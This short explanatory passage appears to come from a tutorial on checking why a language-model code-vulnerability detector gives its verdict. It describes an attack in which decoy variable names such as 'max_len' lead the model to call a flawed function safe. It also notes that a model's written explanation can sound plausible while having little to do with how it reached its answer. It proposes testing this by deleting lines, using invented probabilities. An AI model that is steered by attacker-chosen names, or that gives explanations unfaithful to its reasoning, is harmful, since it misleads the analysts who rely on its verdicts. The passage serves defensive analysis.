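A language model can also generate a written explanation of its verdict. For the attacked `greet`, the explanation might be that the function is safe because `max_len` limits the length. This is the most readable kind of evidence, but here it is wrong about the program, since nothing uses `max_len`. It could still correctly describe why the model gave its verdict, if the variable did change that verdict. But a model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and an attacker who chooses the names also influences the wording of the explanation.

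Researchers can use a separate tool to translate the model's internal activity into text instead of relying on the model's own account, but that translation can also be wrong.

Either kind of text can give an analyst a hypothesis to test. If the text mentions `max_len`, the analyst can delete the line containing it and run the detector again. In the invented example, the probability of "flawed" would rise from 31% to 61%, which would confirm that the variable mattered. The text would have omitted the name `checked`, whose removal raises the probability to 78%.
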